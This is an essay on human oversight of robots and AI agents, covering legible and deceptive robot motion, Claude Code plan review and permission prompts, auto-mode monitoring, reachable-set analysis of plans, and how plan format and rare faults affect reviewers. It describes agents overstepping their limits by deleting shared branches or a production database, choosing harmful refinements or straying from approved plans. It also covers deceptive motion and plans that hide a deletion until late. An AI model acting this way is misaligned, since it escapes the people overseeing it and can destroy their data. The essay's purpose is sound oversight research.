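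The researchers then showed 90 other people only the first half of a movement. People were more confident in the right answer at β = 40 than with the straight path or β = 320. The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for this result, but the accompanying test statistic fits a significant result, so the p-value is probably a misprint. People who saw the β = 320 path were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal. The right limit depends on the situation and the observer, and the researchers list finding it as an unsolved problem.

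### Different viewpoints and a supervisor's corrections

The formulas assume that the observer can see the robot's exact position at every moment. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, includes the observer's viewpoint in the calculation because it biases what she perceives. For example, someone standing at the robot's side may barely notice a swing to the right that is obvious from the front.

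A supervisor is more like a plan reviewer than a tea-making partner is, because the supervisor has to decide whether to stop the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards a different place whenever they thought it was going wrong. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. It moved predictably, legibly or illegibly. In the illegible movements, it started out towards holes other than its target.

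The researchers found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections or better judgements about when to intervene, though they had expected both. With the reliable arm, people stepped in with 16% of a legible path left, compared with 14% of a predictable one. With the unreliable arm, the figures were 4% for legible paths and 5% for predictable ones.

The arm's reliability made much more difference:

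| | Reliable arm | Unreliable arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 3% | 11% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 10% | 2% |

People let more failures pass with the unreliable arm than with the reliable one. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people to trust a reliable robot and overlook its mistakes. They suggest that people hold a reliable robot to a higher standard and give an unreliable one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue could also explain the result, since the unreliable arm needed 48 corrections instead of 16. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second, which is evidence against fatigue.

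The study had only ten people in each combination of reliability and motion, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from legible motion. The task may also have been a poor fit for legible motion. In half of the failures, the arm was going to put the shape down on the bench near the correct hole, and a movement that clearly distinguishes one hole from another doesn't help much with that kind of failure. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person who can see a robot's goal sooner will also stop the robot sooner.

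### Choosing how much to reveal

Most methods for legible motion produce only the most legible path they can find. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a designer choose a value from −1 for the most ambiguous path to 1 for the most legible, with 0 for a predictable one. The method uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a finished result in many small steps. One model produces a path with the chosen value, and another turns that path into commands for the robot.

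To obtain training examples, Shi and colleagues drew many curves from the start to each goal, scored them for legibility and ranked them. The value 0 therefore corresponds to the middle of the ranking. The curve there is close to a straight line only if about as many curves bend towards the other goal as away from it.

In simulated reaching tasks, changing the value moved the paths smoothly from ambiguous to legible. At the maximum setting, the method did about as well as Legibility Diffuser, an earlier system that produces only highly legible paths, though the comparison depends partly on the measure. For one target in the three-dimensional test, both scored 3.95 on a measure based on distance from the other goal. On Shi and colleagues' own measure, based on the probability of the right goal at each position, the new method scored 0.0015 and the older one 0.0033 (lower is better).

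Neither measure penalizes inefficient paths, so either could give a high score to a detour that would baffle people. Shi and colleagues did not test the movements on human observers.

### Using the same model to deceive

A robot that can calculate which goal an observer will infer can also choose a path that leads her to the wrong one. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, reversed the aim and had the robot minimise the probability of its actual goal:

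min_ξ ∫ P(G_actual | ξ_S→ξ(t)) dt

To mislead an observer when there are two cups, the robot exaggerates its movement towards the left one and turns to the right one at the end. The same model can produce a path that alternates between the goals, or one that keeps them as equally likely as possible. An ambiguous path need not look suspicious, since even a straight path to the right cup, with no attempt to deceive, leaves the observer only 60% sure of the goal at the halfway point.

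The researchers first asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot. In 67% of cases, people exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal. They switched between goals in 14% and kept the goal ambiguous in about 5%. When the researchers showed paths to other people, the model's path deceived them almost as well as the animator's. But the strategy that worked best for a single deception stopped working when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly.

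Dragan and colleagues give games and sports as possible uses, and say that the calculation can also help a robot avoid misleading people by accident. They found that deception could improve people's view of a robot but could also damage their trust, especially when it seemed deliberate. Some people didn't believe a robot could deceive them on purpose. Others see intent where there is none, as when one participant in the tea experiment said the robot had "tricked" them while it was using functional motion, which has no deceptive aim.

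### Early clues in a written plan

The distinction between legible and predictable also applies to plans in words. Suppose the reviewer of the database move doesn't know whether the agent is planning a real move or a rehearsal. Either would start by stopping writes, copying the database and checking the copy, so the first three steps are ambiguous, like the straight path to the cup. The agent could make its goal clear sooner by starting with "Tell staff that the old server closes tonight", which would make no sense in a rehearsal. But a reviewer who already knew that the move was real might find this step unnecessary, since the shortest plan doesn't need it.

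Dragan and Srinivasa mention that Stefanie Tellex and colleagues applied the idea to language, using the same mathematics to generate a robot's requests in everyday English. Most plans are much longer than a request, though, and an AI can more simply state a plan's goal in the first line. A reviewer can also read the last step first, whereas someone watching a robot arm has to see the movement in order.

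She may not do so if the plan is long. A sixty-line plan that reads like a rehearsal until line 57, where it deletes the old copy, is structured like the deceptive reach for the left cup. Stating the deletion in the opening summary would prevent this, provided the summary is honest.

A more serious limitation of using movement as a substitute for a plan is that it reveals the goal only after execution has begun. When a robot reaches for a cup, that may be early enough, since a person can still push the arm aside before it touches anything. But if the first sign of a software agent's goal is the command that deletes a database, it is too late to intervene. Even a perfectly legible movement reveals only the robot's goal, so an observer who correctly guesses which cup it is reaching for still doesn't know whether it has detected the glass behind the cup.

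## How much detail to show: plans and permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code has two ways of asking for approval before it acts. A permission prompt shows the user one command to approve or reject, while Plan Mode shows a plan for the whole task. Users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

### Why users reject more plans than commands

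Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands, which they often approve by reflex. That is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations.

Plans may contain more to object to, because each one combines many decisions. Suppose users object to any one decision 3% of the time, as they do with commands, and each plan contains 16 independent decisions. They would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶ of the plans, or about 39%, even if they paid no more attention to plans than to commands.

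A rejection may also be a request for changes. A reviewer who objects only to step 5 of the database plan might reject the plan, ask the agent to keep the old copy for a week, and approve the next version.

The people answering may also differ. Plan Mode users have chosen to review a plan, whereas many users have opted out of permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 3% covers only the commands that people are still asked to approve.

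Three kinds of data would help to separate these explanations:

- The company could put the same fault, such as deleting the wrong server, in a plan for some users and in a single command for others. If more people caught it in the plan, that would be evidence of closer attention.
- Experts who didn't know the users' decisions could judge a random sample of real plans and commands, which would show how many deserved rejection.
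- A record of what happened after each rejection would show how often users approved a version with one line changed.

Without such data, the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how well people review plans. If 10 plans in every 100 had a serious fault, the 39 rejected plans might include all 10, or only about 4 if people rejected plans at random. In He and colleagues' study of everyday errands, people trusted flawed plans as often as perfect ones.

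### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic ran an experiment with planted faults, but only for commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

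The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second language model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it considers too risky. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, since the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

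Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. Another possibility is that people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so they make up a larger share of those who reach 50.

The experiment didn't include any plans, so it can't show how well people review them. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a deleted folder would do them no harm, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic, which was arguing for making auto mode the default, doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused in this study. Those figures matter because a check that refuses everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands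 on their own projects as the testers' 13.6%, they would miss most of them.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the database move.

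### How developers use plans

Independent research gives some support to the ideas that plans get more attention and that rejecting one is part of a negotiation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. They found that the developers put a lot of effort into drafting plans with their agents, partly to avoid repairs later, but rarely watched the agents work. One developer described questioning the agent's choices, such as why it needed two classes (units of code).

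Developers had trouble deciding how detailed a plan should be. One complained, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." He gave the example of a program for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent would add the stop, but he wanted a setting for how long it should last. Developers often couldn't tell in advance how much explanation an agent needed, or when explaining would take more effort than the agent saved. Many divided the work into small tasks that they could test separately.

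Several participants also treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done and checked the plan instead of reading all the code. This is risky because the agents tested by Oota and colleagues often departed from their own plans.

These interviews show what some developers do, but not how common it is. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants gave their agents fairly small tasks.

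Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because relying on AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. They want developers to build in deliberate friction that makes people stop and think at important points. They base their argument on earlier research and don't test the proposal. The paper also cites the interview study and shares an author with it, so the two aren't fully independent.

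### What a yes permits

Even a careful reviewer may not know what she is allowing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user might have meant only those on their own computer.

Auto mode makes the same kind of mistake. An earlier version let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as permission.

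In planning terms, the user approves a high-level step and the agent then chooses a refinement, the more detailed steps that carry it out. The methods in an HDDL file list the permitted refinements of each task. Suppose a plan consists of the single step "migrate the database", and the agent knows four ways to do it:

| | Refinement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stop writes, copy, check, switch | All records are on the new server, and the old copy remains |
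| B | The same, then delete the old copy | All records are on the new server only |
| C | Copy while customers are ordering, then switch | The new server lacks some recent orders |
| D | Stop writes, copy, switch, delete the old copy | Any records damaged in the copy are lost for good |

### When an agent can fill in the details later

Planning researchers have studied high-level steps mainly because they save work. In an example that follows the model in Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, an agent must choose nine commands in a row, with three options each time. Searching directly could mean trying 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences. If the agent first plans three stages, again with three options for each, it has 3³ = 27 sequences of stages to consider. Each stage then has 27 possible sequences of three commands, which adds 3 × 27 = 81, for a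 total of 108.

This works only if the stages don't interfere with each other and the agent never has to go back and choose different stages. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if a planner can turn every high-level solution into a detailed one, provided a detailed solution exists. Bacchus and Yang call this a strong requirement that real hierarchies often don't meet. They therefore use *p* for the probability that a solution can be refined to the next level. If *p* is 0.9 and a plan needs three refinements, a single line of choices reaches the most detailed level about 73% of the time (0.9³). In their experiments, planning in levels saved work only when most high-level solutions could be refined, and otherwise it sometimes slowed the planner.

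If this property fails, a reviewer's approval may not last. She might approve "migrate the database to db-new", and the agent might then find that db-new is too small. The agent should then go back to her, because choosing another server would be a new plan.

But even if the property holds, it guarantees only that at least one refinement works. Refinement A alone satisfies it, and the agent may still choose D.

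*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives a stronger guarantee. If the high-level description is what the paper calls a sound abstraction, the agent can refine each step separately and be certain that the whole sequence achieves what the high-level plan achieved. The guarantee covers only conditions that the high-level description can express. If the description includes which server the application uses but not whether the records are intact, both A and D satisfy it.

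### Every outcome has to be acceptable

Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed describing a high-level step by its reachable set, the set of all states that some refinement of the step could lead to. For "migrate the database", this set contains the results of A, B, C and D. In *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, Wolfe uses the idea to judge whether a high-level plan works without first looking at its detailed versions.

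Call the reachable set R and the set of states that satisfy the goal G. A planner needs only one state that is in both:

R ∩ G ≠ ∅

A reviewer has a different question. If F is the set of states she wants to forbid, she needs R and F to have nothing in common:

R ∩ F = ∅

"Migrate the database" passes the planner's test because of A, but fails the reviewer's because of C and D.

The planner's approach is called angelic semantics because it assumes that whoever chooses the refinement will choose in the planner's interest. This is reasonable for a planner, which makes the choice itself. The reviewer, however, leaves the choice to the agent. If the agent's only goal is to get the application running on the new server quickly, it may prefer D to A because D skips a 15-minute check. She should therefore judge the step as if the agent will pick the worst refinement available, which computer scientists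 call a demonic choice.

The exact reachable set is often too large to list, so Marthi, Russell and Wolfe use two approximations. The smaller set contains only states that the step can definitely reach, and the larger one contains all of those it can reach and perhaps some others. The reviewer can use the same two sets:

| What she finds | What she should do |
|---|---|
| The larger set contains no forbidden state | Approve the step |
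| The smaller set contains a forbidden state | Refuse the step or restrict it |
| Only the larger set contains a forbidden state | Ask for more detail |

A program can also work out a short summary of a step. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (de Silva, Sardina and Padgham, 2017) distinguishes "must literals", which hold after every successful way of carrying out a step, from "mentioned literals", which appear somewhere in its refinements but may or may not come true. In the example, the application is on the new server after all four refinements, but the deletion occurs only in B and D. A reviewer could therefore see "Always: application on new server. Possibly: old copy deleted" beside the step. The "Possibly" line could include false alarms, because some effects in the refinements may never happen.

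She can then restrict the step without writing out every command, because a step has enough detail when every remaining way of carrying it out is acceptable. "Migrate the database with writes off, compare every record before the switch, and delete nothing" excludes B, C and D. It can leave out the order of the tables, because no order leads to a forbidden state.

Two steps that are each acceptable can cause harm together. Suppose another agent has permission to "remove servers that the application no longer uses". Once the first agent has finished A, the old server fits that description, so the second agent may delete the copy the reviewer wanted to keep. *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* warns that ignoring the wrong details can lead agents to build plans that don't work. It proposes attaching summaries to high-level steps so a planner can find such conflicts without expanding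 every step.

All of this is harder with a language-model agent because it doesn't have a fixed list of refinements. It can invent a fifth way to migrate the database after the reviewer has approved four. In practice, its reachable set depends on what its passwords and permissions allow, so a restriction such as "delete nothing" still needs enforcing.

### Enough detail to answer a question

A reader may also want more detail because a step seems strange. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) treat a less expert reader's model as a simplified version of the planner's, missing some facts but correct as far as it goes. Their method searches for the least detail that will answer the reader's question.

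Suppose the sales manager thinks only about where the data is and which server the application uses, and not about whether writes are on or whether anyone has checked the copy. She asks, "Why can't the agent just copy, check and switch, without stopping orders?" That plan works in her simplified model.

As in model reconciliation, a program adds facts to her model, in this case until her alternative fails:

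1. It restores copy-checked. Her plan still works, because it includes the check.
2. It tries writes-off instead. Her plan now fails at the first action, because copying requires writes to be off.

So the answer is "Copying requires writes to be off", and the program can leave out the rule about checked copies. If she had asked why the agent doesn't copy and switch without a check, either fact alone would have been enough.

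Sreedharan and colleagues search through the possible simplified models, including when they don't know which one the reader has. They also study greedy methods, which add whatever looks most useful at each step and so may miss the shortest explanation. In their tests on various problems, they could compute explanations efficiently.

As with contrastive questions, this depends on what she thinks to ask. A sales manager who doesn't ask about the backups won't learn about them, so her questions can't be the only way she gets the details she needs before approving a plan.

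### Where to put the detail

These results support describing reversible steps briefly and irreversible ones in detail. "Copy the database to db-new" can stay as one line. The description of the deletion should name the server and folder, list everything else that will be lost, and state the condition that must hold first. The reviewer can ask for more detail about any other step.

The agent can use the same rule to decide when to interrupt her. If it asks for separate approval only before a deletion or another step that it can't undo, she won't have answered 50 routine prompts by the time the important one appears. Anthropic already applies a similar principle in auto mode, where the agent can edit files inside a project without consulting the checking model because version control keeps a record that people can review. None of these studies tested the rule itself, so the case for it combines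 the reachable-set argument with the evidence that attention runs out.

Its weak point is that somebody has to identify the irreversible steps beforehand. Anthropic lists misjudging an action's reach as one reason agents do damage, such as when an agent thinks a shared resource is only for testing. An agent that makes this mistake will also describe the step too briefly. At DataTalks.Club, removing a few duplicate servers sounded routine, but the command deleted the production database.

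A step can also become irreversible after the reviewer has approved it. Going back to the old server within a minute of the switch would probably lose very little, but going back an hour later could lose an hour's orders.

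## How the format of a plan affects the errors people find

Two equally detailed plans can differ in how easily a reader spots a mistake. The agent could present the database move as a paragraph, as code or as boxes joined by arrows, and a company would want to know which format makes an early deletion easiest to notice. One direct comparison of such formats comes from school mathematics.

### Four ways to show the same solution

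In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 125 students at two American universities checked step-by-step solutions to word problems. One problem was to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The answer is 50, but a solution that left out the conversion from inches to feet would give 7,200.

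Each student used one of four formats. Plain text described the steps in sentences. Interactive text showed one step at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back. Interactive pseudo-code showed each step as a line of a program, and the interactive graph showed quantities as boxes and calculations as arrows between them. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps and named the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

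| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People were significantly better at detecting and locating errors with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The differences in time could be due to chance. The paper prints the same test statistic, 13.12, for the overall comparisons of detection, location and time, so at least two of the three values are probably copying errors. The conclusions about individual formats rest on separate tests.

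The graph did best, but the experiment can't show that the graph itself was the reason. All three interactive formats also put a summary of the problem beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour and added the step controls. Interactive text had all of these but no graph, and it accounts for 7.1 of the 12.1 points by which the graph beat plain text. The three formats did not differ significantly. A company that can't draw graphs of its plans might therefore get much of the benefit from a good summary and consistent colours.

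In the experiment, the summary listed the quantities in the problem, which gave students a reliable reference to compare the steps with. A summary would be harder to trust in a real review, because an agent that has misunderstood a request may well repeat the misunderstanding in its summary.

### Missing steps

The faulty solutions covered nine types of error, including wrong calculations, confused units and missing steps. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats for any single type. The format may still matter for missing steps, because each student saw only one solution with a missing step, giving about 31 judgements per format. With so few judgements, even a difference between 71% and 84% would come down to four students.

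Missing steps are also easier to find in the solution to a mathematics problem than in a plan, because the problem contains everything the student needs to work out the answer herself. A reviewer of the database plan has no such complete statement of the task.

A graph might help her find one kind of omission, such as the missing test between the switch and the deletion in the Python script. If an arrow meant "this step happens only if that one succeeded", a reader could see that no arrow led from the switch to the deletion. But the agent can include only what it knows about, so the graph would omit the report job, just as the text does.

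### When almost every item is faulty

Nine of each student's ten solutions contained an error. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio so that each student could judge all nine types of error without getting tired.

Locating the error is a better test, because a student can't find the wrong step just by rejecting every solution. A useful format should also leave people willing to accept sound work, but each student saw only one sound solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the graph made people too suspicious.

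In a company, by contrast, most of the plans a reviewer sees are sound. Psychologists have studied how the rarity of targets affects people who look for weapons in luggage or tumours in X-rays. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which cites these figures, lists similar results for driving hazards, baggage images and skin lesions.

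Experts at work also seem to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in normal screening and 12% in the later session. The two settings also differed in other ways. For example, no patient's treatment depended on the second reading.

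### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, though they don't usually become worse at telling targets from other things. They may also give up the search sooner, which for a reviewer would mean stopping before the end of the plan.

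Signal detection theory separates these two abilities. Suppose each plan gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, and she rejects it if the impression exceeds a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions from faulty and sound plans, in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. If the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

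share of faulty plans rejected = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of sound plans rejected = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. Take a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and 1,000 plans, of which 20 are faulty:

| Criterion | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Faulty plans approved | Sound plans rejected needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 3 | 155 |
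| 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 6 | 65 |

Raising the threshold cuts her mistakes from about 160 to about 70, so it makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad. But it also doubles the number of faulty plans she approves, and approving the deletion of a customer database is far worse than sending back a sound plan. Her ability to recognise a fault is the same in both rows.

The opposite shift happens when targets are common, and Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* notes that such searches produce many more false alarms. The students in the mathematics experiment may therefore have become readier to reject solutions as they went along, which would have raised their scores. This affected all four formats, so it doesn't explain why the graph did better than plain text, but it makes 85.6% a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer would catch at work.

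### Getting reviewers to expect faults

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one increased detection, and it also produced more false alarms. It placed short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback on each answer among longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback.

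Feedback seems to work by teaching people how often to expect a target. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people missed rare targets more often when they received feedback throughout, since most of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In a test with road hazards, rarity had an effect only when people received feedback. In some categorization tasks without feedback, people even began to put more items in the rare category.

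For plans, this suggests occasionally slipping in a batch with planted faults and telling the reviewer immediately which faults she missed. A separate program would have to prevent agents from executing these plans. Afterwards, the reviewer would probably send back more plans that have nothing wrong with them. A company might accept that for plans that delete data, but not for every change to a web page.

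The comparison with photographs is limited because someone searching a suitcase knows roughly what a knife looks like, while someone reviewing a plan may need to notice that a line is missing. Detection of dangerous commands fell during Anthropic's experiment. This could be because people stopped expecting trouble, but fatigue would explain it equally well.

### Code that looked fine

Reviewers who expect faults also need to know how to look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an agent for six short programming tasks. They could read and edit the agent's code, try it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They had to run each function through a set of basic checks before handing it in, and the instructions warned that passing these checks didn't guarantee the function was correct.

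In two of the tasks, the agent's code was right. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch, such as a function that added up customers' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. They left the other 43 in the code, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Rarity can't be the main reason they fixed so few, because about half of the solutions that first passed the checks had a silent defect.

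Nearly everyone did some checking of their own. The researchers traced how far it got:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
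| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

The largest group of failures came from checks that were unlikely to reveal an error. Asking the agent to "check" its code or rerunning the same example gives a reassuring result whether or not the refunds are wrong. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund exposes the error, because the total should be zero.

Success also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged classes when one began just as another ended. Average confidence was above 4 in both tasks. More experienced programmers did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

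People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the defect, 62% compared with 43%, so a company that judged reviewers by their visible activity could reward the wrong ones.

A recent failure may have briefly made participants more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing their results for the first three tasks, but practice could also explain this.

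These results suggest that a plan should pair each step with a test that would reveal a fault in it. For example, instead of the general instruction "Check the copy," the plan could include "Change one record in a test copy and confirm that the comparison reports it." A comparison that only counted records would fail this test. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't try this approach, and writing such a test still requires someone to think of the right fault.

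### Experiments with plans

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied AI plans directly. The study gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the draft that followed from it. Two of the plans were sound, and three contained a planted fault: a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a revision of council minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary.

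The researchers kept the plans the same and varied the questions that came with them. One group had to say what a step assumed. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote comments on the plan and draft, and the researchers recorded whether each participant identified the fault or correctly found none.

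The group asked about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. The difference between them was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than no question. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful. As with the interface that lists an agent's assumptions, people's impressions were a poor guide to what they caught.

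The result is harder to interpret because a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses the order of all four groups, making the assumptions group the least accurate. It also shows people being more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted figures. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had predicted the chance of a wrong answer instead of a right one, but Ghosh and colleagues present the figures as accuracy.

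Research on diagrams of plans relies more on people's opinions. *CogInstrument* (2026) compares ordinary chat with an interface that shows the reasoning behind a planning task as a graph. Participants gave the graph a median rating of 6, compared with 5 for chat, for help diagnosing mismatches between what they wanted and what they got. One said the graph could display contradictions between requirements, such as a small budget and expensive tastes. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) combines diagrams of a model's reasoning with automatic error warnings and reports interviews with 16 people about this combination. The program also flags claims for which it finds no evidence either way. This catches more errors, but most warnings could be false alarms if nearly all steps are sound.

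The format may also affect the agent. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tests web agents with plans written as a sequence, a checklist, pseudo-code or a narrative. On hard tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for the four formats overlapped in eight of the nine combinations of planning and executing model. The exception was when GPT-4.1-mini executed its own plans, where it did better with a narrative than with pseudo-code. The format a company's reviewers read best might therefore differ from the one its agent follows best, and the company would then need a reliable way to translate between them.

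None of these experiments compares how many faults people catch, before an agent acts, when they see its plan as text and when they see the same plan as a diagram, timeline or checklist. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the draft was already on the screen, so people could find a fault in the plan by noticing its result. Someone reviewing the plan for the database move can't do that before the move happens.

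A realistic test would be expensive, which helps explain why researchers use so many faulty items. If one plan in 50 has a fault, a participant who reads 50 plans judges only one faulty plan. Suppose people catch 70% of faults with one format and 85% with another. Researchers would need about 120 participants per format, or 6,000 plan readings per format, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.
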